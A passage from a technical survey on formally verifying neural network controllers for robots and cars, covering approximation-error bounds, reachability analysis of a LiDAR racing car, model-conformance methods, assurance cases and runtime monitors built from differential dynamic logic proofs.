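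However, the network uses up most of the tolerance. Such a tolerance normally covers distortion from the converter's switching, but Schwan and colleagues assigned all of it to the network. On a real converter, that distortion and any errors in the model would have to fit within the remaining 0.027.

The converter that the researchers built ran a different network, which imitated an optimiser that lacked a robust design. The network's largest error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the command range. The researchers still proved that the converter was stable near the operating point by showing that the optimiser's cost function decreases at every step, even when the network chooses the command. The hardware settled in 2.33 milliseconds and stayed within its limits. A controller with a large worst-case error can therefore still be stable, but its stability is harder to prove.

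Fabiani and Goulart applied the method to their spring systems, which had four to eight state variables. They trained networks of 41 to 73 neurons on 20,000 examples each, and computing the largest error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. All six networks were accurate enough to bring the masses close to their resting positions. Four also met a second condition, which guarantees that the masses come to rest exactly there. The other two performed almost as well as the optimiser in simulation, so the second condition is probably stricter than necessary. The limits on the error depend on quantities that Fabiani and Goulart estimated numerically, so the certificates are only as reliable as those estimates.

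None of this would work for the KUKA arm at present. The position of its hand depends nonlinearly on the joint angles, so the optimiser does not have the required form. The arm's network also has thousands of nodes, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with their number.

### Bounding the error with dense training data

The method of Alsmeier and colleagues, published in October 2026, also works for nonlinear plants. It relies on the fact that neither the optimiser's command nor the network's can change much over a short distance. Take any state x and the nearest training example x*. Between these two states, the optimiser's command changes by at most its Lipschitz constant L_MPC times the distance, and the network's by at most L_NN times the distance. If the network's error at the training examples is at most ε_D, then

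error at x ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN)·‖x − x*‖ + ε_D

An engineer who wants to keep the error below ε therefore needs a training example within (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN) of every state.

They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as state variables. The tolerance was 0.05, or 10 per cent of the command range, and ε_D was 0.01. With L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, every state had to be within 0.04/6.65 = 0.006 of an example, which required 6,417,883 examples. The trained network was about 35 times faster than the optimiser. In 100 simulated runs it violated no limits, and its largest error was 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of the tolerance.

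Because of this unused tolerance, the optimiser is much more cautious than it needs to be for this network. It has to stay 0.05 away from both ends of the command range, which makes the range 20 per cent smaller. With the published constants (L = 1.11, L_u = 0.05 and an extra disturbance of 0.001), the permitted range of each concentration also shrinks by about a quarter over the ten-step plan.

The proof has two weak points. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced the network's Lipschitz constant during training, but they only estimated the optimiser's constant from 10,000 sample states, so the optimiser's command might change faster between those states than the estimate allows. The command can also change abruptly between regions where different limits apply. The theorem therefore requires the nearby training example to lie in the same region as x, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that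 dense data alone does not ensure this.

The amount of data needed also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The reactor needed about 50 examples along each of its four dimensions. At the same density, the 11 inputs of the KUKA network would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ examples, 100 billion times as many as Nubert and colleagues used.

The table compares four of the networks, with errors as percentages of the controller's output range.

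| | Training examples | Tolerated error | Error found | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues, reactor | 1.6 million | 0.26% | above the tolerance in 0.13% of runs | statistical |
| Benazet and colleagues, wrench | 1.5 million | 2% | above the tolerance in 2% of runs | statistical |
| Schwan and colleagues, converter | 5,000 | 10% | at most 7.3% | exact maximum |
| Alsmeier and colleagues, reactor | 6.4 million | 10% | at most 0.17% in 100 runs | Lipschitz bound of 10% |

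The exact method needs the fewest examples because the solver checks the states between them. The small tolerance in the first row shows how demanding a robust design can be, but it is still much larger than an older design allowed. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that the older design would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ for the same reactor, which no network could achieve.

### Checking the plan's cost instead of the command

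Two different plans can be almost equally good, so a network controller can be stable without matching the optimiser's command. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) therefore certify stability using the plan's objective value rather than how closely the commands match. Their network outputs a sequence of commands. If the sequence violates a limit, solving a short series of simpler optimisation problems corrects it.

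A robust design tightens the limits in advance to allow for the network's error, whereas this method corrects the network's plans while the controller runs. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, 38.56 per cent of the plans were valid before correction and 99.92 per cent were valid after at most ten rounds of it. These rates are for the 6,372 states used to train the network, so they may be lower for new states. With the correction, the controller took 1.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 140 milliseconds for the full optimiser.

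The stability proof requires every plan to be valid and to have a cost at most η·d² + β above that of the best plan, where d is the distance from the target state and η and β are constants. Each step has a cost of at least q·d², where q is another constant. If η is smaller than q, the optimal remaining cost falls by at least (q − η)·d² − β per step. Far from the target, this amount is positive and the plant moves closer. Near the target, β can exceed the first term, so the proof guarantees only that the plant ends up in a region around the target, which is smaller when β is smaller.

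To find β, Wang and colleagues divide the possible starting states into small regions and calculate a bound for each. Part of the calculation uses 165 random samples per region, which gives 99 per cent confidence that the bound holds for at least 95 per cent of the states in that region. The procedure could examine up to 200 regions, so the confidence that all the bounds hold together is lower than 99 per cent. Wang and colleagues also state that the probabilistic result does not by itself prove stability, because the theorem requires the bound to hold for every state and the tanks could pass through one of the exceptions.

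## A racing car verified in a model and then driven on a track

Most of the networks discussed so far imitated a control law, a table or an optimiser. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, used trial and error to train networks to steer a small racing car, so they had no reference controller and no approximation error in the strict sense. They verified the networks themselves, inside a model of the car, its laser sensor and a hallway. Of the twelve networks they later drove in the real hallway, seven had passed verification. One of those seven crashed in all ten runs because the laser readings differed from those in the model.

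### The car and its model

The car is one-tenth the size of a real one and drives through hallways that form a square, turning right at each corner. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which sends out laser rays in many directions and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each. A full scan has 1,081 rays. Each network receives the distances along 21, 41 or 61 of them and outputs a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees ten times a second. The throttle stays constant.

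The plant model is a standard one for slow cars with front steering. With position (x, y), heading θ, speed v and steering angle δ, the rates of change are

ẋ = v·cos θ, ẏ = v·sin θ, θ̇ = (v/0.45)·tan δ

where 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. A fourth equation brings the speed up to about 2.4 metres per second. At that speed the car travels 24 centimetres between two commands, and full steering turns it by about 8 degrees. A right-angled turn at full steering takes only 11 commands, so a few wrong ones can put the car into a wall.

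The sensor model determines which wall each ray hits. It calculates the length of the ray by dividing the car's distance from that wall by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall. In the model, every ray returns the true distance, up to a maximum of 5 metres.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out commands in simulation and the training algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. Each step without a crash earned 10 points, and a crash lost 100. Large steering angles on the straights also lost points, because smooth steering is easier to verify. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. Every network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 nodes and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU.

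### Computing every place the car can reach

The goal was to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the hallway, never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall during the next 7 seconds, which is long enough to get through the first turn. The car's body takes up much of the 30 centimetres, since the model treats the car as a point midway between the axles.

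Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states instead of single runs:

1. Start with a set that contains every position, heading and speed the car might have.
2. Calculate the range of distances that each ray could return from these states.
3. Bound the network's output over all these readings.
4. Push the set through the vehicle equations for a tenth of a second, allowing every steering angle within the bound. The result contains every state the car can be in at the next command.
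5. Check whether the new set comes too close to a wall. If it doesn't, go back to step 2, until all 70 control steps are done.
6. If the set does come too close, split the starting range into smaller pieces and analyse each one separately.

A simpler example shows why splitting is necessary. Let x be a car's offset from the centre line, let the command be u = −0.5·x, and let the next offset be x + u. If x lies between −1 and 1, the true next offset lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that tracks only ranges adds the command's range (−0.5 to 0.5) to the offset's range (−1 to 1) and gets −1.5 to 1.5. The computed range grows even though the car moves towards the centre, because the method ignores how u depends on x. Splitting the offset's range into 20 pieces of width 0.1 shrinks the combined result to between −0.55 and 0.55. But each piece still becomes 50 per cent wider at every step, so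 splitting alone would not keep the computed range small for 70 steps.

Better tools keep track of how the network's command depends on the car's offset. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, which rewrites the network as differential equations and passes them, together with the car's equations, to a solver called Flow*. The solver represents each set of possible states by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. Suppose the offset x is between −1 and 1, and the network's command, which is added to x, is −0.5·x, give or take 0.01. The next offset is then 0.5·x, give or take 0.01, so it lies between −0.51 and 0.51. Only the small error interval accumulates from step to step.

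All these methods over-approximate, so they can raise false alarms but never miss a collision in the model. When the computed set touches an unsafe region, the tool described in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) runs 1,000 random simulations. It returns "unsafe" if one violates the property and "unknown" otherwise.

### Why about 40 rays was the limit

With 21 rays, five of the six TD3 networks passed when the researchers cut the starting range into 40 pieces of 5 millimetres each. The software crashed on the sixth. Two of the six DDPG networks passed, but only with 100 pieces of 2 millimetres each, and verification of the other four ran out of time even with 1-millimetre pieces.

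Ivanov and colleagues put the limit of the method at around 40 rays. That figure is based on one network with 41 rays, for which 98 of the 100 pieces passed. The other two had not finished after 24 hours, so the proof is incomplete. Another network with 41 rays and both networks with 61 failed.

A piece took between one and two and a half hours on average with 21 rays, and more than three hours with 41. The complete proofs for the seven networks therefore needed roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time each, though the pieces can run in parallel. Only about a tenth of this time went into analysing the network. The rest went into the car and, above all, the sensor, for two reasons:

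- Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, depending on where exactly the car is. The tool has to follow both cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.
- A ray that is nearly parallel to a wall is very sensitive to the car's heading. One metre from a wall, a ray at 75 degrees to the perpendicular measures 3.86 metres, and one at 77 degrees measures 4.45. Two degrees of uncertainty therefore become almost 60 centimetres, whereas for a ray that meets the wall head-on they make a difference of less than a millimetre.

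A network's size mattered less than its smoothness. The two larger TD3 networks that passed took no longer to verify than the smaller ones, while none of the larger DDPG networks passed.

Running the controller more often also makes the proof harder. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that a controller normally performs better when it acts more often, but the analysis then needs more steps to cover the same period and accumulates more error. In earlier work on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, raising the frequency above one command per second reduced the area that researchers could prove safe.

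Tools have improved since 2019, but they still trade precision for scale. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines the forward analysis described above with a backward analysis that starts from the unsafe or desired states. The method outperforms earlier tools on a set of benchmarks. However, the networks it verifies receive the plant's state directly, so verifying them does not involve the step from the state to the laser readings, which was the hardest part of verifying the racing car.

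### What happened in the hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car with each of the twelve 21-ray networks in a real hallway of the same dimensions. The hallway had reflective surfaces, which can deflect a ray so that the sensor registers no obstacle in that direction. The researchers made ten runs per network with most of these surfaces covered and ten with the hallway as it was. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall. Grouping their results by the outcome of the proof gives this table:

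| | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified in half-centimetre pieces (all TD3) | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified in 2-millimetre pieces (both DDPG) | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not verified (four DDPG, one TD3) | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified networks drove safely in 91 per cent of runs and the unverified ones in 90 per cent. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. The results show that the model was fairly accurate there, but they do not show that verified networks were safer, since the unverified ones did about as well. A network may fail verification only because the computed sets were too large.

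In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm predicted the outcome far better than the proof did. The TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60. The two verified DDPG networks did worse than three of the four unverified ones. Among the networks that passed, the size of the pieces was more informative than the verdict. Ivanov and colleagues interpret a need for very small pieces as a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. This pattern is only plausible, because the second row has just two networks, both trained with the same algorithm.

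The researchers blame the LiDAR for the crashes, including those with the surfaces covered, where some faults remained. They have good evidence for this. When they removed five random rays around the turn in simulation, four of the networks behaved much as they had in the real hallway:

| | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 nodes per layer, network 1 (verified) | 24% | 0 of 10 |
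| DDPG, 128 nodes per layer, network 2 (not verified) | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 nodes per layer, network 1 (verified) | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 nodes per layer, network 1 (verified) | 83% | 9 of 10 |

Once they knew the fault, Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a network that could cope with missing rays, but neither algorithm they used produced one.

### What the proof is worth when the model is wrong

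The proofs remain valid after the crashes because they apply only to a car whose rays always return the true distance. The real car did not meet this assumption near the glossy surfaces. If the sensor model is even slightly wrong, such a proof no longer applies and gives no indication of how the car will behave.

Verification still helps to find the cause of a crash. If a car hits a wall while using an unverified network, the fault may lie in the network or in the model. Verification shows that the network's decisions are safe for every sensor reading the model allows. If the car still crashes, the cause must be a reading or a movement that the model leaves out, or a difference between the network in the proof and the software on the car.

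An error in the plant model can be just as damaging, even when it looks small. Tran and colleagues verified a network that keeps a car at a distance from the car in front. The car in front suddenly brakes, and the gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. With a linear plant model, the network passed when the car in front started at 29 to 30 metres per second. When they added a friction term of 0.0001·v², the network violated the requirement at every starting speed they tried. At 30 metres per second, that term changes a car's steady acceleration by only about 0.045 metres per second squared. A violation means that the gap became smaller than required, not that the cars collided, but the proof from the linear model is still of little use for a car on a road, where there is friction. The second model also treated time as continuous, which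 may have contributed to the violations.

### Enlarging the model until it covers the measurements

One remedy is to measure how far the real machine departs from the model and enlarge the model's sets to include those departures. Nubert and colleagues did a simple version of this by designing the robot arm's controller to tolerate more than the largest deviation they had measured. Recent work turns this into a general procedure with a statistical guarantee.

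In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) start with a model that predicts a single course of events and add uncertain terms to it, for example to the friction or the sensor reading. An optimisation program then finds ranges for these terms that keep the model's reachable sets as small as possible while containing every measured run. They call the resulting model reachset-conformant. Conformance here relates a model to a machine, whereas earlier sections used the term for two controllers that behave alike.

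Future runs may still leave the sets. If the program fits p parameters to n test runs, and a new run comes from the same conditions as the tests, the expected probability that it stays inside is at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

Lützow and colleagues tried the procedure on a car brake on a test bench, in hot, cold, wet and corroded conditions. They fitted a model to six tests, and two further tests fell within the model's sets. Six tests are far too few for a useful guarantee. If the program had fitted six parameters, for example, the formula would give only 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take 599 tests. The researchers say that their tests only demonstrate the method.

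They also prove that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, including in a feedback loop. For a car like the one in the hallway, one team could fit the sensor model and another the vehicle model, each from its own measurements. The combined sets are usually larger than those of a model fitted to the whole car. After a change to the hardware, engineers can enlarge the ranges by judgement, but the statistical guarantee does not apply until they have new measurements.

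How closely the model must match the real car depends on the property being verified. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three levels of match and test them on simulated systems and on measurements from an industrial robot. For "the car never touches a wall", each measured position only has to lie in the set of positions the model allows at that moment. For a property that links several moments, such as "the car returns to the centre after every swerve", the model must be able to reproduce the whole measured sequence. The strictest level also requires the internal states to match, so engineers have to measure those too.

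#### The racing car again, with measured perception errors

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues, including Ivanov, returned to a car of the same type, with 21 rays, but divided the task differently. A network, followed by a filter, estimates the car's heading and distance relative to a planned path, and a fixed rule steers fully left or fully right depending on the estimate. The reachability tool therefore needs only a bound on the estimate's error, not a model of the rays.

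They obtain that bound by conformal prediction, a statistical method that Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain for engineers in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. If 1,000 measured errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the bound for 95 per cent confidence is the 951st error (0.95 × 1,001, rounded up). A new error from the same distribution as the measured ones stays below this bound with a probability of at least 95 per cent, whatever that distribution is.

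Verifying the car requires an error bound that holds throughout a run. Treating each of 50 steps separately would require 99.9 per cent confidence at every step, and the bound would then be the largest of the 1,000 errors. Because the errors are mostly small and cluster near the corner, Geng and colleagues divide the hallway into regions and calculate a separate bound for each. They choose the regions so that the reachable sets stay small.

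With nine regions, they showed at 95 per cent confidence that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls over 50 steps. The computation took 212 hours. Ivanov and colleagues had required 30 centimetres. If the 21 centimetres are measured from the car's centre, as the vehicle equations suggest, they leave little or no room for the body. The researchers also collected all their errors in simulation, so the bound covers a reflective wall only if the simulator reproduces how such a wall affects the rays.

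Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and design a controller that tolerates it. They tested this in simulation on a small wheeled robot and a pendulum. The bound does not cover the difference between the simulator and the physical robot, which needs separate evidence.

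#### When the enlarged model no longer supports a proof

Enlarging the model would not have made the proofs succeed for the car in the unmodified hallway. If a wall is 1 metre away and the ray is lost, the sensor returns 5 metres. A model that covers this has to allow both readings for every ray that might hit a reflective surface. The network's possible commands would then vary widely, and the computed sets would soon reach the walls. That result would be correct for the DDPG network that crashed every time, because a model that includes its real behaviour must include the crashes. The engineers would at least have learned about the problem before the first run.

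Training can give a network some tolerance for unmodelled effects. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a network on a small region of starting states with random disturbances, then test it on new random cases. If the network fails a case, they add that case to the training set and continue. If it fails none, they enlarge the region and repeat. This produces a network and a region of starting states for which, at a chosen confidence, the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit. This guarantee also applies only to the simulator.

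Curcio and colleagues ran their networks on a physical quadrotor and a physical cart that balances a pole. Networks from the last stage of training, which had large verified regions, worked better than those from the first stage and better than conventional controllers, including under strong disturbances. They therefore propose using the size of the region to measure how ready a network is for the real machine. In the hallway, too, networks that passed with larger pieces coped better with faults that nobody had modelled, so in both cases the margin by which a network passed was more informative than the fact that it passed.

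### The assurance case patterns of Kaur and colleagues

Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks*, made the question of the model's accuracy an explicit part of the argument. Their top claim, G1, is that the real system is safe. Two claims together support it:

- G2: the model of the system, with the actual network in it, is safe.
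- G3: the model is a valid representation of the real system.

Verification tools can supply evidence only for G2. Kaur and colleagues propose two patterns for doing so, depending on the tool.

The holistic pattern uses tools that analyse the closed loop, such as Verisig, and needs no separate requirement for the network. The modular pattern splits G2 into two claims. G4 is that the network has a certain property, for example that its output stays within given limits. G5 is that the model is safe with any network that has this property. Tools for single networks, such as Reluplex, can support G4, and conventional verification tools can support G5 because it does not involve the network's weights.

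The modular pattern also suits networks that imitate a reference controller, although Kaur and colleagues do not discuss them. The property in G4 would be that the network stays within ε of the reference, and G5 would be that the closed loop tolerates any error up to ε. Optimisers that reserve a tolerance for the network's error, like the one for the robot arm, supply the evidence for G5.

#### An emergency brake that relies on a camera

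Kaur and colleagues illustrate the modular pattern with a simulated car approaching a stationary one on a highway. Its emergency brake uses radar within 30 metres and, at longer range, a network that analyses camera images. A car at highway speed needs more than 30 metres to stop, so the requirement is that the network never fails to detect the stationary car in time.

The images have 600,000 pixels, far too many for a proof. Kaur and colleagues therefore accept falsification, a systematic search for counterexamples, as evidence. The search tool replaces the network with a simple function of two inputs, the coordinates of the stationary car. It looks for positions where this function fails and then checks the network on images of the car in those positions.

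Finding no failure is good evidence only if two further claims hold: the search sampled enough positions, and the simple function fails wherever the network does. The second claim concerns another approximation error, between the network and its simplified copy. Kaur and colleagues mark this claim as undeveloped, meaning that the assurance case does not yet support it, and call for new techniques that could.

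#### The racing car's assurance case

The holistic example is Ivanov and colleagues' racing car. G1 is the claim that, from a stated set of starting positions, the car's distance from the walls is always greater than zero. The evidence for G2 is Verisig's result. G3 rests on two subclaims, one for the vehicle equations and one for the sensor model.

The argument for the vehicle equations is that they are known to suit front-steered cars at speeds below 5 metres per second. This supports the choice of model but does not bound its error. The argument for the sensor model is weaker, because the model assumes a noiseless LiDAR in a hallway of known shape. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that validating such models is difficult and name it as a main direction for future work. They also stress that their examples are meant to illustrate the patterns, not to convince anyone that the systems are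 safe.

With the reflective surfaces uncovered, the crashes on the track are a rebutting defeater for G3, the sensor subclaim, because they show that it is false there. G1 therefore fails, although G2 remains true. An engineer could restrict G1 to hallways without reflective surfaces, but the verified networks still crashed in 6 of 70 runs with most of those surfaces covered. The restriction would have to exclude every LiDAR fault, and someone would have to show that no such fault occurs.

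Kaur and colleagues suggest extending the patterns with monitoring during operation. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) studies such monitoring for a simulated car that uses one of the DDPG networks from the original study, and tests it with three or five missing rays and with added noise. A monitor could support the narrower claim that the car detects readings the proof does not cover. The assurance case would also need to show that the car can stop in time, given that at 2.4 metres per second it travels almost a quarter of a metre before the next command.

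G3 also needs stricter wording. A model can be accurate on average and still omit the rare reading that causes a crash. A proof about the model applies to the real car only if the model's sets contain everything the car does, a condition that Lützow and colleagues test with measurements. Their guarantee is probabilistic, so G1 would have to be too. If a new run has a 99 per cent probability of staying within the model's sets, and the proof shows that those sets never touch a wall, the assurance case can claim that at least 99 per cent of runs under the tested conditions are free of collisions.

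## A highway car: proving a safe range of commands instead of a match

Each of the racing car's proofs covered one network for seven seconds. A highway car drives for hours, and its engineers may retrain its network many times. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car never collides, however long it drives, if every command stays within a range called a control envelope. The proof applies to any controller that stays within the envelope, so a network doesn't have to match a reference. Both networks they trained sometimes issued commands outside it. When a monitor corrected the first network's unsafe commands, the car didn't crash in simulation.

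### The model and its assumptions

The task comes from a case study for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. A car drives in a single lane with another car ahead of it or behind it. Prebet and colleagues describe both cars in differential dynamic logic (dL). A dL model can combine the assignments and choices of an ordinary program with differential equations that govern how positions and speeds change between commands. Platzer explains in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* that engineers use dL to justify control algorithms for machines such as aircraft, trains and robots. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

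The proof assumes the following:

- The controlled car chooses a new command at least every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.
- Its brakes always achieve some minimum deceleration. They may achieve more, up to a maximum, and the force may vary during the trip.
- The other car may brake or accelerate as hard as its limits allow, at any moment. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit.
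- At the start, the controlled car is far enough from the other to avoid a crash.
- The controller knows both cars' positions and speeds exactly.

The theorem uses symbols for the reaction time and braking limits, so it holds for any values of them. Prebet and colleagues prove separate theorems for following another car and for driving ahead of one, where the safe response is to accelerate away. The model contains only one other car, so it does not cover a car that has to brake for the vehicle in front and accelerate away from the one behind.

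### A braking-distance envelope

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and are 5 metres long. The front car can brake at up to 9 metres per second squared, but the following car can count on only 6. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the front car can stop in as little as 50 metres, while the following car may need 75. If both brake now, the following car must start more than 75 − 50 + 5 = 30 metres behind, measured from front bumper to front bumper.

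Any other command delays the braking by up to T seconds. If T is 1 second and the car holds its speed, it travels another 30 metres before braking, so it needs 60 metres. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it covers 31.5 metres, reaches 33 metres per second and then takes 90.75 metres to stop. It therefore needs 31.5 + 90.75 − 50 + 5 = 77.25 metres.

| Command | Distance needed, T = 1 s | Distance needed, T = 0.1 s |
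|---|---|---|
| Brake | 30 m | 30 m |
| Hold speed | 60 m | 33 m |
| Accelerate | 77.25 m | 34.5 m |

These distances define the envelope at this speed. With a reaction time of 1 second and a distance of 70 metres, for example, the controller may brake or hold its speed but may not accelerate.

The proof for unlimited time is an induction over the control cycles. Its invariant, a condition that stays true throughout, is that the car could still stop behind the other car by braking at the minimum rate. This is true at the start, and every command in the envelope keeps it true until the next command, so it holds after any number of cycles. By contrast, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) notes that tools based on reachability analysis rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps.

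### Why ε drops out

If a reference controller starts braking at 80 metres and a network starts at 65, then between those distances the reference brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the network holds its speed. The approximation error is as large as the braking command, so no useful conformance proof could succeed. Yet both controllers are safe, because the envelope permits either command at those distances.

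The envelope also removes the difficulty networks have with jumps, because the network doesn't need to switch from "hold speed" to "brake" at a particular point. It may start braking at any distance above 60 metres.

The Segway's network failed to refine its control law in process algebra because the law permits exactly one output for each input. The highway car's specification permits many, so refinement is possible. The car's networks score three commands (brake, hold speed and accelerate), and the car carries out the one with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a controller of this form refines the envelope if it passes the envelope's safety check. The remaining step is to show that a particular network passes that check.

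### Checking each command while driving

ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, turns a proved envelope into a formula that a program can evaluate. The formula relates the values before and after the controller runs, and it is true only if the envelope permits the change. For the highway car, it amounts to the table's distances, written out for every speed. Because ModelPlex derives the formula with a proof, engineers don't have to translate the envelope into a runtime check by hand.

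The original formula also mentions quantities that the network neither receives nor sets, such as the time since the last command. Prebet and colleagues proved that a shorter formula is equivalent to it if the surrounding software keeps time correctly and converts the winning score into the right acceleration, so the guarantee also depends on that software.

A car can use the formula on the road in two ways. A runtime monitor replaces any forbidden command with a fixed fallback, which is braking when the other car is ahead. A shield instead selects the permitted command with the highest score. If the network's first choice at 70 metres is to accelerate, the monitor brakes, while the shield can hold the speed. Both treat the network as a black box, so its size doesn't matter and a retrained network needs no new proof.

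### Proving the condition in advance

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that uses the same ModelPlex formula before the network is deployed. The method aims to prove that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state where the invariant holds. If this is proved, the dL safety proof applies to the car for unlimited time, and the car needs no monitor. The check involves only the network's inputs and outputs, because the dL proof already covers the car's motion.

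Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, whereas a braking distance contains the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that works in three steps:

1. It encloses each curved condition between straight-line bounds and divides the inputs into regions.
2. It passes each region to an existing verifier, which looks for inputs that might violate the condition.
3. Around each such input, a ReLU network is a single linear function. The tool substitutes that function into the original curved condition and checks exactly whether a violation exists.

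Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to networks for the vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu, which advise pilots to climb or descend. They took the safe envelope from earlier published work on this system. The system has one network for each previous advisory, and they examined eight, assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe, leaving out the output "clear of conflict". In one of these proofs, the straight-line bounds alone raised false alarms, which only the exact check removed.

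The other six networks were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the aircraft is climbing on the system's advice when the network changes the advice to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. Even the two networks proved safe can cause near collisions when the other aircraft also climbs or descends.

A cruise-control network gave unsafe commands for about 3 per cent of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the unsafe regions. They then proved it safe everywhere except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over. The proof took about two minutes. A reachability tool needed almost 12 minutes to show safety for a tenth of a second of driving, and only for 0.009 per cent of the states. The example is more a test of the method than a realistic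 model of a car, because its maximum braking would be ten times gravity if the units were metres and seconds.

They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the analysis found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The simulated gusts were random, so they hardly ever came in the particular sequences needed to cause a crash.

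### Two highway networks

Prebet and colleagues trained their first highway network by reinforcement learning in highway-env, the simulator supplied with the case study. The network had two layers of 256 nodes. They tested it in 1,000 runs with the simulator's normal traffic, and in 1,000 more where the front car made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its minimum braking force. Every run started in a state where braking could still prevent a crash. The table shows their published rewards, which are the simulator's score for good driving.

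| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, normal traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward, normal traffic | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Crashes, emergency stops | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward, emergency stops | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The offline analysis took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network's command left the envelope, even though the network looked perfectly safe in normal traffic. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Most violations did not lead to a crash in normal traffic because the envelope allows for a front car that brakes as hard as possible, and the simulated one seldom did.

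For the second network, the researchers changed the training so that other cars often made emergency stops and most runs started in states where a crash was avoidable. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 nodes, because analysis time can grow exponentially with network size. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency stops. The analysis still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

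These counts don't show that the second network was worse than the first. The second analysis covered up to four other cars instead of one and assumed different brakes, and the number of regions is a poor measure of how much of the input space they fill. But neither network passed, so the offline method has produced counterexamples and no safety proof for the highway car.

### The gap between model and simulator

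Some simulated cars crashed even though they braked as the proof requires. This happened in 181 runs in normal traffic and 40 with emergency stops, all starting from the second network's unsafe regions. The theorem rules out such crashes, so the simulator must have differed from the model. Prebet and colleagues call this the model-to-simulation gap and found several causes:

- **Commands.** In the simulator's original configuration, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 10 and the target drops from 20 to 15, the car speeds up. The networks supplied with the case study used this configuration, which contradicts its written specification, so Prebet and colleagues changed it and trained their own.
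- **Traffic.** The program that drives the other cars was designed to study congestion, and its cars rarely brake hard. The first network therefore had little opportunity to learn how to respond.
- **Brakes and starting states.** During training, the car always had its full braking force, and runs seemed to start from only a small part of the permitted states.
- **Motion.** The simulator moves the cars in small time steps, whereas the model's cars move continuously.

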